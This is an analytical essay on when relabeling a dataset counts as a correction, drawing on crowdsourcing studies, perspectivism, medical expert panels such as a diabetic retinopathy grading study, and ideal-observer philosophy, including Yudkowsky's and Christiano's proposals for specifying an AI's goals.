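In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) tested an earlier version of these scores on 975 sentences from medical abstracts, with 15 workers per sentence. Medical students supplied the expert labels, one student per sentence. The team measured precision (the share of accepted labels that are right), recall (the share of right labels that are accepted) and F1, which combines the two.

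| Labels from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdTruth | 0.860 | 0.962 | 0.908 |
| Expert | 0.899 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
| Majority vote | 0.924 | 0.781 | 0.847 |
| One randomly chosen worker | 0.222 | 0.776 | 0.346 |

CrowdTruth's advantage over majority vote is higher recall. The earlier version scored each label by the cosine between that label and the item's vote counts, and the team accepted labels that scored at least 0.6. If 8 workers choose one relation and 7 choose another, the scores are 0.75 and 0.66, so both relations are accepted, while a majority vote keeps only the first.

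The comparison is less decisive than it appears in the table. The researchers chose the 0.6 threshold because it gave the best F1 on these same sentences, and the difference between CrowdTruth and the experts was not statistically significant. For the answer key, they accepted labels on which crowd and expert agreed, and one of the researchers decided the rest. When they used the experts' labels as the key instead, majority vote did about as well as CrowdTruth on this task. The test is also an odd fit for the theory that disagreement is worth keeping, because the researchers had to settle every disagreement to run it.

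### Weak and strong perspectivism

CrowdTruth is one version of a broader approach called perspectivism. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish a weak form from a strong one. Under weak perspectivism, a project collects many people's judgments of each item and reduces them to one label, perhaps by a weighted vote or at a meeting where everyone can speak. Under strong perspectivism, it keeps all the labels and uses them to train or evaluate the model. For example, it might train the model to predict each annotator's answer separately, or the share of people who would choose each label.

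Someone who believes in a single true label can accept weak perspectivism. One of its methods is to ask at least 12 people about each item and discard the item unless a statistically significant majority agrees. With two labels and the usual 5% threshold, that means at least 10 of 12 people. The woman behind the van would probably stay in the dataset once people had a clear view of her, and the scooter rider might well be dropped. Strong perspectivism does challenge the idea of a correction, because it keeps no single label to correct.

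Basile and colleagues apply their approach to medicine as well as to matters of taste, and point to low agreement among doctors. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.25 in one study of ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 in one on detecting ischemia, a shortage of blood supply, from recordings of brain activity. But low agreement alone doesn't show that several labels are right, because whether a patient's brain is short of blood doesn't depend on what the people reading the recording think. Basile and colleagues accept that some disagreement comes from error or inattention, and they list separating it from differences of perspective as an open problem.

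More recent work extends the approach to preference data, which developers use to train chatbots. People say which of two answers to a prompt they prefer, and most public datasets record one preferred answer per pair. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that this erases human label variation, a term Barbara Plank introduced in 2022 for differences between labels that people give for valid reasons. They want developers to preserve this variation for its own sake, even where it doesn't improve a model's performance. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

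In one of their examples, a user asks for five blue cocktails. One annotator prefers an answer that goes straight to the recipes, and another prefers one with a friendly introduction. Asking which annotator is right seems pointless. In another example, the prompt asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One answer is a plain no, the other is that the question is open, and the annotators split again. Here one answer may be better supported than the other, and treating the split as a difference in taste assumes that neither is.

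In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 120 works in this area and add that rating answers on a scale and choosing between two answers produce related but different judgments. Switching formats could therefore change a project's labels even if no one's opinion changes.

### Whether anything is left to correct

Aroyo and Welty claim that truth outside mathematics is relative and closely tied to agreement. Taken literally, this means that relabeling can never correct a mistake. If a label is right because people agree on it, then the label they agreed on earlier was right at the time, and relabeling only replaces one accepted answer with another.

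Their own example of an aging label shows the difficulty. A sentence says that Osama bin Laden used money from his construction company to support fighters against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. They say that annotators would have labeled him a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001, and that both labels are valid for their time. The meaning of "terrorist" need not have changed between the two labels, because bin Laden had done more by then and annotators knew more about him. Merely calling both labels valid doesn't distinguish a new fact from a new definition.

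In practice, Aroyo and Welty reject some labels. They consider the experts' "causes" label on the hemophilia sentence a misreading, and they filter out careless workers. This fits a weaker claim, that an item can have several right labels and still have wrong ones. In another of the tests by Dumitrache and colleagues, workers tagged short sound recordings, and one worker heard a balloon popping where another heard a gunshot. The researchers consider both tags reasonable. Both are reasonable descriptions of what the recording sounds like, though "dog barking" presumably would not be. At most one of the two tags correctly identifies what made the sound.

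On the weaker claim, a relabel is a correction if it replaces a label outside the range of valid labels with one inside it. It is difficult to determine where that range ends without assuming that each item has a single correct label, which the view rejects.

### Asking annotators to check their own reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this in *VariErr NLI*, the dataset of sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues later analyzed. Four annotators labeled the pairs as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral, with more than one label allowed, and explained their choices. They later judged all the explanations, including their own. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it upholds their own explanation.

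One item pairs a statement that a newspaper preprint might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment and wrote "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", apparently having misread the cents as dollars. All four annotators, including that one, later rejected this explanation. Two others chose neutral because the text gives only the low end of the price, and everyone accepted that reasoning. The method needs results like this, in which the annotator who made the mistake recognizes it and nobody has to impose an official answer.

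The fourth annotator's label on this item is harder to classify. They chose contradiction because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. In the second round they rejected their own explanation, so the label is an error by the study's definition. But two of the other annotators, half the group, accepted the explanation.

| Labels kept | Explanations | Labels on the 500 items | Labels per item | Agreement (alpha) |
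|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose author upheld them | 1,712 | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that at least two other annotators upheld | 1,601 | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

By the study's definition, 129 of the 878 labels, or about 15%, were errors. Removing them raised agreement but left an average of one and a half labels per item, which supports the claim that error and valid variation occur together. The further rise to 0.69 is weaker evidence, since deleting labels that other people reject tends to raise agreement whatever the reason for the rejection. The team also drew its items from an existing collection of sentence pairs with low agreement, so these rates would probably not hold for ordinary data.

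Errors in this sense are different from unpopular labels. The same items also had votes from 100 crowdworkers each. Of the 100 labels with the least crowd support, 35 were errors. For each of the other 65, at least one person who had given the label still thought the reason for it was good.

The definition depends heavily on annotators' willingness to admit a mistake, since someone who never admits one makes no errors by this definition. When Chew and colleagues modeled who rejected their own labels, the variance between annotators was 1.41 and the variance between items was practically zero. An annotator one standard deviation above the average had about three times the average odds of rejecting a label. Annotators also saw one another's explanations before they judged their own, so some may have been persuaded to read "contradiction" more strictly, rather than noticing a mistake.

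Suppose an annotator for the city's detector labeled the image of the woman behind the van "no", explaining that it showed only a van. Shown the image again, the annotator sees her and withdraws the label, which is a correction on any view. Suppose the same annotator labeled the cyclist "no" because the instructions exclude cyclists, but now thinks cyclists should count. The annotator may withdraw this label too, and the method would record a second error, although the label was right by the standard used at the time. Few annotators are likely to change their standard this much in a month or two, but a detector may be retrained years after the original labeling.

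### Replacing the annotators with language models

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) repeated the procedure with four language models. The models wrote explanations for each possible label on the same 500 items, then scored how well each explanation supported its label. Their explanations covered between 2.9 and 3 of the three labels per item, compared with 1.8 for the human annotators. Their scores were also poor at identifying the labels that people had withdrawn. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt ranked those labels better than an older baseline that doesn't use explanations. The largest of the four models had 72 billion parameters, and today's leading models might do considerably better.

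In a second experiment, Zuo and colleagues tested the effect of removing the labels that human annotators had withdrawn. They trained two small models to predict how the votes of 100 crowdworkers would divide on new items, once with all the original labels and once without the withdrawn ones. Removing those labels made the predictions worse. The divergence between predicted and actual votes, which is zero for a perfect match, rose from 0.17 to 0.25 for both models. Removing the labels that the language models had flagged also increased the divergence in 23 of 24 comparisons, though usually by less, and it improved F1 in all 24.

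These results don't show that the withdrawn labels were right. The crowd's votes presumably contain mistakes too, and a model trained on cleaner labels will be worse at predicting them. The training also gave equal weight to each label left on an item, so an item with only one label left was treated as unanimous, and unanimity is rare among 100 people. But the experiment raises the question of what a corrected set of votes should look like.

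### Correcting a distribution of labels

Strong perspectivists hold that a project should record a distribution for each item, meaning the share of some population that would choose each label if everyone understood the question and made no mistakes. A recorded distribution can be wrong in several ways, so it can still be corrected in a sense.

The distribution of annotators' labels may include mistakes. In one of VariErr's examples, 72 crowdworkers chose entailment, 25 chose neutral and 3 chose contradiction, and the study's own annotators found contradiction to be an error. If the three crowdworkers made the same mistake, removing their votes changes the distribution to 74% entailment and 26% neutral. Entailment is still the most common label, so a project that recorded only the most common label would have nothing to correct.

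The distribution may also rest on too few people. If two-thirds of a population would choose a label, the difference in that share between two panels of 15 has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, so a drop from 10 votes to 8 could easily be due to chance. Xu and Jurgens also report a study of four language tasks in which individual annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time.

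Or the project may have asked the wrong people. If group $g$ makes up a share $s_g$ of the panel, and a share $p_g$ of that group answers yes, the panel's overall share of yes answers is

$$p=\sum_g s_g\,p_g$$

Suppose 30% of trained annotators and 80% of the general public would call the man on the scooter a pedestrian. In a panel of 80 trained annotators and 20 members of the public, the share calling him a pedestrian would be $0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.8=0.40$, so the majority label is no. With 20 trained annotators and 80 members of the public, the share is $0.2\times0.3+0.8\times0.8=0.70$, and the majority label becomes yes. The share and the label changed only because the panel's makeup did.

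The standard remedy in survey research, which Xu and colleagues recommend for preference data, is to define the target population, record who the raters are, and reweight the answers to match. Weighting the second panel's answers by the first panel's proportions gives 0.40 again, which shows that only the panel's makeup had changed. This works only if someone recorded the earlier panel's makeup, including the characteristics that affect the answers. Xu and Jurgens describe work in which community members labeled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. But they report that demographic traits do not consistently explain disagreement in tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two panels could match in age and gender and still differ in whether their members had read the city's instructions.

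The distribution of votes can stay the same while the reasons for them change. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the similarity of people's explanations depends more on whether they used the same type of reasoning than on whether they chose the same label. A panel might split 70 to 30 on the scooter rider twice, first because most members thought that anyone standing upright is on foot, and later because most thought that anyone a car could injure should count. Cyclists would also count under the later reasoning.

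The hardest case for the strong perspectivist is one where the same panel changes its answers. Suppose 100 people all said that the cyclist was not a pedestrian when the city first collected its labels, and 70 of them now say that he is. None of them misread the image on either occasion. Each distribution accurately records what the panel thought at the time, so the strong perspectivist has no reason to call the change a correction. Calling it one requires a standard other than the panel's own answers. If the city had kept the panel's original explanations, it could at least check whether they had been applying the rule that excludes cyclists.

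## The view that experts who discuss a case should decide it

Doctors often have to diagnose conditions that no single test detects without error. Researchers measuring the accuracy of a new test for such a condition have nothing reliable to compare it with, so many ask a panel of specialists to decide which patients have the condition. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that did this, most often for psychiatric disorders, heart disease and lung disease.

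Supporters of this view cite earlier research suggesting that several clinicians interpret a test more accurately than one. A panel can also interpret each result in light of the rest of the patient's record, as a doctor would, while a fixed formula combines test results the same way for every patient.

Discussion lets experts point out evidence that others missed, which a vote can't do. Suppose two specialists look at a photograph of the back of an eye and see nothing wrong, while a third notices a small hemorrhage near the edge. By majority vote the eye is healthy. If the three talk, the third can point to the spot and the others can look again. If it is blood, they should change their minds even though they were the majority. Dawid and Skene's method would weight the third specialist's answer by how that person had done on other images, whereas discussion lets the panel weigh the evidence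 in this image.

There is some evidence that discussion brings out reasons. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye-care professionals learned which of their labels on difficult cases were wrong, and some also saw specialists' discussions of those cases. Those who saw the discussions understood the rationale for the correct diagnosis significantly better.

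On this view, a relabel is a correction if competent people agree on the new label after hearing one another's reasons. This is a more demanding test than asking five people whether an image shows a pedestrian. It suits the woman behind the van, since a trained observer might spot her first and point her out to the others, but it is less suited to the man on the scooter, whom everyone can see, because the question is whether he counts as a pedestrian. In medicine, doctors usually have both the training to spot a condition and the authority to define it, since patients leave the exact limits of a word like "retinopathy" to them, but it is less clear who has the authority to define "pedestrian".

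### How panels reach a label

Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues (2025), in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, sorted 318 more recent studies by procedure.

| Procedure | How the panel reaches a label | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Members answer alone, and a rule such as majority vote combines their answers | 33% |
| Consensus | Members discuss every case | 27% |
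| Staged | Members answer alone, then discuss the cases on which they differ | 11% |
| Tiebreaker | Members answer alone, and another expert decides the cases on which they differ | 8% |
| Unclear or not reported | | 21% |

When panel members answer independently, they can't sway one another, but a member who has noticed a hemorrhage can't point it out to the others. Using a tiebreaker, often a more senior colleague, is quick, but the label then depends on one person. Discussion lets members share evidence, but their answers are no longer independent, and Bertens and colleagues note that members' influence on one another can help or harm. A separate question is whether a second panel would reach the same verdicts.

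Only about 5% of the studies recorded how certain the experts remained about each patient. Some dropped the patients on whom the experts disagreed. Kellerhuis and colleagues advise against this because removing the hard cases makes a test look more accurate. The phrase "consensus diagnosis" is also ambiguous, since some researchers use it for any panel's verdict and others for agreement after discussion. In *The LEADING guideline*, Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 reporting standards for such panels and found that 30 published studies had omitted a third of them on average. They warn that using a panel does not by itself guarantee a valid assessment.

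### Three specialists and 1,813 photographs

The best-known study of panel discussion in machine learning concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is a leading cause of vision loss. Doctors grade it on a five-point scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. The signs can be tiny, such as microaneurysms, which are small bulges in the blood vessels, and hemorrhages not much larger. In earlier studies, the kappa between graders ranged from 0.40 to 0.65.

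Krause, Gulshan and colleagues used the staged procedure in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017). Three retina specialists each graded the photographs alone, then reviewed every image with any disagreement, partly in live sessions, until they agreed. Of the 1,958 photographs, 1,813 were clear enough to grade.

The final consensus graded 210 of these as moderate or worse. Working alone, the specialists had found 74.4%, 74.6% and 82.1% of those cases, and a majority vote of the three would have found 88.1%. The discussion picked up the other 25, of which 22 had a majority grade of "no retinopathy". False alarms were rare. Of the eyes that the consensus graded below moderate, each specialist had also graded about 99% below moderate.

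If the specialists' misses were independent, at least two of them would find about 87% of the cases, close to the 88.1% observed, and at least one would find nearly 99%. So in most of the 25 cases, one specialist had probably seen the disease and been outvoted.

Across the whole set, the consensus grade differed from the specialists' own majority grade on 113 images. It was more severe on 97 and less severe on 16. The most likely explanation, as in the audit by Nahum and colleagues, is that small things are easy to overlook.

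Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs. Their majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 photographs. A retina specialist reviewed each of these and recorded a likely reason for the difference.

| Likely reason | Images | Consensus more severe | Consensus less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 (36%) | 63 | 6 |
| Artifact or real lesion | 39 (20%) | 6 | 33 |
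| Hemorrhage or microaneurysm | 30 (16%) | 16 | 14 |
| Extent of the lesions | 26 (13%) | 9 | 17 |
| Hemorrhage or not | 19 (10%) | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 (5%) | 5 | 5 |

Most of these reasons concern what is physically in the eye. For example, an artifact is often a speck of dust or a flaw on the camera lens that resembles a microaneurysm. Krause and colleagues report that disagreements about artifacts recurred across many images for this reason. A mark that appears in the same place in different patients' photographs is not in anyone's retina, and a panel that notices the repetition has evidence that no single image provides.

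### Corrections and refinements in the same sessions

When the panel found a microaneurysm that two members had missed, the new grade was a correction, because the microaneurysm had been there before the discussion and such findings had always counted toward the grade on that scale.

The panel also used a written rule to correct some labels for a second condition, macular edema, which is swelling at the center of the retina. The protocol required graders to refer a patient for treatment if fatty deposits called hard exudates lay within one disc diameter of the center of vision (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye). Some of the specialists had been using two disc diameters. After discovering this, the panel reassessed every image that might be affected and applied the written limit. The errors came from using the wrong limit rather than misreading photographs, and the panel could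 identify them because the protocol specified the correct one.

But the same project had used the two-diameter limit when it adjudicated 3,737 other photographs to tune its algorithm. An eye whose only exudate lies one and a half disc diameters from the center would count as referable in the tuning set but not in the test set. Both labels would be the consensus of retina specialists, and each would be correct under the rule used for its set.

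At first, the specialists differed a good deal in where they drew the lines between grades, and the published definitions didn't settle every case. For example, it was unclear whether a photograph centered on the macula and showing many hemorrhages was moderate or severe. The specialists worked out more precise definitions, and many of their disagreements then disappeared. Krause and colleagues describe the new definitions as refining the traditional ones while staying within them. If that is right, the resulting label changes were also refinements.

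That depends on whether the traditional definitions left those cases open, and only the specialists who refined the definitions judged this. If most eye doctors had been grading such photographs as moderate without hesitation, a panel that moved them to severe would have changed the standard. All three specialists said afterward that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. Precision alone doesn't move the boundary between grades, but it means that a competent doctor using the ordinary definitions might grade some of these eyes differently without making a mistake.

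Some cases fall in between. Whether a red dot is a microaneurysm or a small hemorrhage is a fact about the eye, and without other findings it determines whether the grade is mild or moderate. But a photograph may not show which it is, and then the panel needs a working rule for such dots.

Thirteen images went from a majority grade of moderate to a consensus grade of severe. The consensus grade doesn't show whether the specialists spotted more hemorrhages in these images or agreed to treat the same hemorrhages as severe.

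The project's algorithm provides some separate evidence that many of the changes were corrections. Krause and colleagues measured its performance by the area under the curve, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Sharper images hardly improved its performance on mild or worse disease when it was measured against the majority labels, but raised it from 0.952 to 0.984 when it was measured against the consensus labels. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less of the coarser images and about seven of the sharper ones, so the consensus labels seem to depend on small marks that really are in the photographs. This is little evidence about where to draw the line between moderate and severe disease.

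### Scoring specialists against their own consensus

The best specialist found 82.1% of the eyes that this specialist and two colleagues later agreed were diseased. This is not the same as the share of all diseased eyes that the specialist finds, because the specialists' first grades helped to produce the standard used to assess them.

The panel could not catch errors that all three members shared, because it discussed only the images on which they differed. An eye that all three graded as healthy kept that grade. Suppose 40 such eyes had moderate disease, in addition to the 210 in the consensus. A specialist who found 168 of the 210 and none of the 40 would score 80%, but would really have found 168 of 250, or 67%.

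Another problem is that a persuasive expert can sway the consensus and then look accurate when measured against it. Suppose one specialist calls 20 borderline photographs moderate and another calls them mild. Whoever wins the argument is scored as right on all 20, and the other as wrong, regardless of who reads photographs better. In the actual study, one specialist agreed with the consensus noticeably more often than the other two. That specialist may have read the photographs most accurately, or may have argued best about the borderline ones.

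The closest standard term for this is incorporation bias. Bertens and colleagues use it for studies in which the panel sees the result of the test it is helping to evaluate. The test may then get too much weight and look more accurate than it is. Kellerhuis and colleagues found that 18% of studies had given the panel this information, and they recommend withholding it. The panel could also decide twice, first without the test result and then with it. Neither remedy works for a panel member's own first opinion, because the member can't forget it.

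The three ophthalmologists took no part in the consensus, so scoring them against it avoids the problem. Individually, they found 74.9% to 76.4% of the moderate or worse cases, slightly more than two of the three specialists did. Being on the panel therefore gave those two specialists no visible advantage, and the gain from adjudication seems to come more from the discussion than from the specialists' greater skill at spotting cases.

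Outsiders face a different unfairness, because they are scored by definitions that the panel sharpened without them. This may explain some of the 26 disagreements over the extent of lesions. In the table, the reviewer attributes the disagreement on eight other images to a missed microaneurysm or hemorrhage, even though the consensus grade is lower than the ophthalmologists' grade. An ophthalmologist who overlooks a lesion should give a lower grade, so unless the reviewer misfiled these eight, the specialists seem to have missed something. The paper nevertheless presents all 193 disagreements as errors by the ophthalmologists.

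### A panel that overrules an older label

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had a new panel regrade knees from a public collection of X-rays. The collection's labels grade osteoarthritis from 0 (none) to 4, with 1 for doubtful cases. The study used 25 knees labeled 0 and 25 labeled 2 or higher. A radiologist and two trainees graded them without seeing the old labels, then met to settle their differences.

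The panel put 23 of the 50 knees in the doubtful category. It moved five knees from healthy to definite disease and none in the opposite direction, so the collection's original readers appear to have missed five cases.

But the new panel also graded higher on average than the old readers, 1.43 against 1.22, so it may just have had a lower threshold for calling a knee diseased. Agreement among its members before the meeting was slight, with a kappa of 0.18 on the full scale. And some knees that had received the same set of three grades from the members were given different consensus grades at the meeting. Differences between the images may have justified this, but the discussion followed no fixed rule that a reader could check. Baltay and colleagues conclude that they have two conflicting expert standards and can't say that one corrected the other.

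Members in the retina study could point to a lesion, but the experts in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) rated AI responses about mental health, where there is nothing comparable to point to. On boundaries, one expert gave 92% of the responses a 2, while another spread ratings across 3, 4 and 5. The paper attributes this to a difference of principle about what an AI system must disclaim, and argues that adjudication would force one expert to abandon a clinical philosophy. One position may still be better than the other, and people sometimes give up a principle because they have heard a better argument. But a consensus on these ratings would not by itself show that an expert had changed their mind for that reason.

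A small trial of a dementia panel suggests that experts may come to agree without learning much more about a case. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts diagnosed eleven patients from written summaries. Average consensus was 52% before they met and 94% afterward. Their average confidence was 85% before the meeting and did not rise. If the meeting had mostly turned up decisive evidence, we might expect their confidence to have risen, though it was already high enough to leave little room for an increase.

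### Recording why the experts disagreed

A panel could make its labels much more informative by recording the reason for each disagreement. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, while testing an AI system that answers questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors treat over many years. The answers are scattered across dozens of documents per patient.

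The team prepared 500 questions about 100 patients. Two oncologists answered each question without seeing the other's answer and agreed on 326. A senior hematologist then compared the conflicting answers, along with the evidence each oncologist had cited, and could adopt either answer or write a new one. The hematologist settled 143 more questions, and the team excluded the remaining 31 because either both oncologists or the hematologist had declined to answer.

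| Reason for the disagreement | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|
| Both answers mean the same thing | 39.2% |
| One oncologist made a slip that would not affect treatment | 36.4% |
| The two reached conclusions that would lead to different treatment | 8.4% |
| The question or the record was ambiguous | 7.0% |
| Both were correct at different levels of detail | 3.5% |
| One oncologist had declined to answer | 5.6% |

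In about 43% of these cases, then, both original answers were right, so anyone who treated every adjudicated label as a corrected mistake would be badly misled. Adjudication corrected the slips, but it was closer to refinement in the ambiguous cases, because the hematologist had to choose a reading that the question left open.

The categories are less helpful for the disagreements that matter most. "Different treatment" describes the consequence of a disagreement but not its cause. One oncologist may have overlooked a lab report, or the two may have defined relapse differently. Only the first is a mistake in reading the record. One person, who had also drafted the questions and trained the oncologists, made all of these decisions without a second review.

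The reference answers also contained errors. In one run, the AI system gave different answers on 115 of the 469 remaining questions. The hematologist reviewed these and judged that both answers were defensible in 39 cases, and that the system was right and the reference wrong in 11. A second oncologist re-sorted 46 of the 115 without seeing the hematologist's verdicts and agreed fairly well (kappa 0.67). The review did not cover the other 354 questions.

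The 11 are good candidates for corrections. The records and the wording of the questions were the same as before, and each question had a cutoff date that excluded later documents. The remaining doubt is whether the hematologist had since come to interpret some of the questions differently.

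## The view that the right label is what an idealized labeler would give

On the fourth view of correctness, the right label is the one people would give if they were free of the limits that every real panel has, such as fatigue, blurred images, and deference to a persuasive colleague. A label can be right even if nobody is ever free of these limits, as long as there is an answer to what someone free of them would say. The verdicts of actual panels are evidence about that answer.

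Let $K$ be a concept such as "pedestrian", $S$ the judge or group of judges, and $C$ the conditions under which they judge. The proposal is then

$$x \text{ is a } K \iff S \text{ would call } x \text{ a } K \text{ under conditions } C$$

The double arrow means "if and only if". $S$ could be one annotator, the engineers who wrote the city's instructions, every competent speaker of English, or an imaginary being with no human weaknesses. $C$ could require only a sharp image and ten minutes to look at it, or include knowledge of every relevant fact and unlimited time to think.

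Even under modest conditions, the proposal has an advantage over counting votes because it allows for a mistake that every annotator shares. If all five members of a panel miss the woman behind the van, a majority vote and the Dawid-Skene method both produce the label "no". But each of the five would have called her a pedestrian after seeing the next frame of the video, so "no" is wrong under the proposal.

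### Whose judgment, and at what date

The cyclist is a harder case. Suppose the city's engineers would have excluded cyclists however long they thought about it, because they wanted to count people on foot, but people today, equally well informed and with as much time, would include them. The right label then depends on whom $S$ refers to.

| Whose judgment counts | Old label "no" | New label "yes" | How the relabel comes out |
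|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers as they were when they wrote the instructions | right | wrong | a changed standard |
| People as they are now | wrong from the start | right | an apparent correction |
| People as they are whenever someone gives the label | right at the time | right now | a changed standard, with no error on either side |

Philosophers call tying the definition of $S$ to particular people at a particular time "rigidifying". Rigidifying to the present has an odd result, because every later generation can do the same. A panel in 2026 can call the engineers' label an error, and a panel in 2036 that has gone back to excluding cyclists can call the 2026 label an error. Each would be right by its own version of the formula. This could happen, because real people's considered judgments shift over the years.

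Only the first row fits the definition of a correction used so far, which requires the old label to be wrong by the concept as originally meant. That version is also the hardest to apply, because the engineers may have left and nobody asked them about most cases.

### From ideal observers to reflective equilibrium

The proposal comes from ethics, where philosophers used it to explain what makes an act right or wrong. Some have read David Hume and Adam Smith as holding a version of it. Jason Kawall describes Roderick Firth's 1952 paper "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" as perhaps the best-known explicit defense. Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. His observer knows all the non-ethical facts, can imagine them vividly, has no personal stake, feels no partisan emotion and judges consistently, but is otherwise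 a normal person.

The observer's knowledge must be restricted to non-ethical facts, because if the observer already knew which acts are right, the observer's reaction couldn't explain what makes them right. Similarly, an ideal labeler can know everything about the street, the bicycle and the traffic laws, but can't start out knowing whether cyclists are pedestrians.

John Rawls worked with judges much more like real people. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he started from considered judgments, the ones people make when they are calm and informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. He set aside judgments that people make hesitantly or while upset or frightened. He then looked for general principles that fit the remaining judgments, and when a principle and a judgment conflicted, he revised whichever seemed weaker. Rawls called the point at which principles and judgments fit together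 reflective equilibrium.

A labeler might be confident that a walker and a wheelchair user are pedestrians and that a cyclist isn't. The principle "a pedestrian is a person on foot" fits the walker and the cyclist but excludes the wheelchair user. The labeler could give up the judgment about the wheelchair user, or broaden the principle to "anyone moving at walking pace". The broader principle includes a cyclist creeping through a crowd, so the labeler has to revise the principle or a judgment again. The result may depend on the order in which the cases come up. People who use the method can also disagree about whether reaching equilibrium makes a judgment right or only gives them a reason to trust it.

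David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (2009, first published in 1989) gives a compact version of the proposal, which says that a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. Lewis pointed out that this leaves open questions, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. His own conditions were fairly modest. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) notes that Lewis required completely accurate powers of imagination, but not knowledge of every truth.

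### Extrapolating what people want

Two writers on AI later took up the idea because they wanted to give a very powerful system a goal that nobody knew how to write down. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the system should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and had together become more like the people they wished to be.

In his simplest example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred chooses A, but in a clear sense he wants B, since he would have asked for B if he had known. An annotator who labels the image of the van "no" because the woman is hard to see is in the same position.

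Most extrapolations are less clear, and Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust one. They carry over to labels quite well:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the outcome is. An annotator who might end up on either side about the scooter rider, depending on which example came to mind first, has a high spread.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. An annotator would be muddled who complained when the project left scooter riders out and complained again when it put them in.
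- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the outcome to the person as they are today. It is short if they would readily agree, medium if they would need long education and argument, and long if they would find the result incomprehensible.

An annotator who sees the next frame and says "oh, there she is" has been idealized only slightly. Yudkowsky recommends that people go no further than this in their dealings with each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should claim that overriding him serves his real wishes. By the same reasoning, an adjudicator may overrule an annotator who still disagrees after seeing the frame and reading the instructions, but can't honestly present the new label as the annotator's own better judgment.

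Yudkowsky would also give distant selves more power to stop something than to start it. He wanted the system to leave a question undecided when spread and muddle are high. A city that followed this advice would record the scooter rider's label as unresolved.

### Delegating in small steps

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Paul Christiano (2012) tried to make such a goal precise. The general strategy, which Nick Bostrom named indirect normativity, is to specify a process for finding the answer instead of the answer itself. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version, in which the value of a possible world is how good I would judge it after idealized reflection. Christiano thought his proposal was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

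The 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, replaces the single leap to an ideal judge with a chain. Suppose an AI can answer plain questions about what its actions would lead to. I look at the possible people I could hand my decisions to, such as myself tomorrow under various plans, and choose the one I trust most, $H_1$. I don't have to work out what $H_1$ will eventually conclude. I only check things I understand, for instance that this person has eaten and is safe. $H_1$ then chooses $H_2$, and so on:

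$$\text{me} \rightarrow H_1 \rightarrow H_2 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow H_{\text{limit}}$$

The AI predicts these choices and takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best. The chain may include people wiser than me, or machines, if someone in it chooses to delegate to them.

The three authors assume that the people involved are basically reasonable and that the AI can keep them safe while they think. They also accept that small errors at each step could send the process off course. If each handover had an independent 1% chance of a serious error, the chance of 100 handovers without one would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. They argue that people already live with this risk, since everyone's choices today shape the person who chooses tomorrow. *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a discussion of the same research, describes the aim as to give people the time and safety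 to work out what they want, rather than to replace their deliberation.

The report argues that if an AI assembled something like a strawberry out of atoms, we shouldn't expect a correct answer to "is that really a strawberry?", because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count. It would instead ask where the object came from. If the object grew on a plant, and that plant grew from the seed of another, its history eventually leads back to an undisputed strawberry plant. The scooter rider is similar in one respect, since an observer could answer every question about his speed, his feet and his motor and still not have an answer about the label.

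### Judgments that track a fact and judgments that determine it

If an ideal judge's verdict always matches the right label, either the judge is very good at detecting a fact that holds independently of the verdict, or the verdict is what makes the label right. Socrates raises the same problem in Plato's *Euthyphro* when he asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

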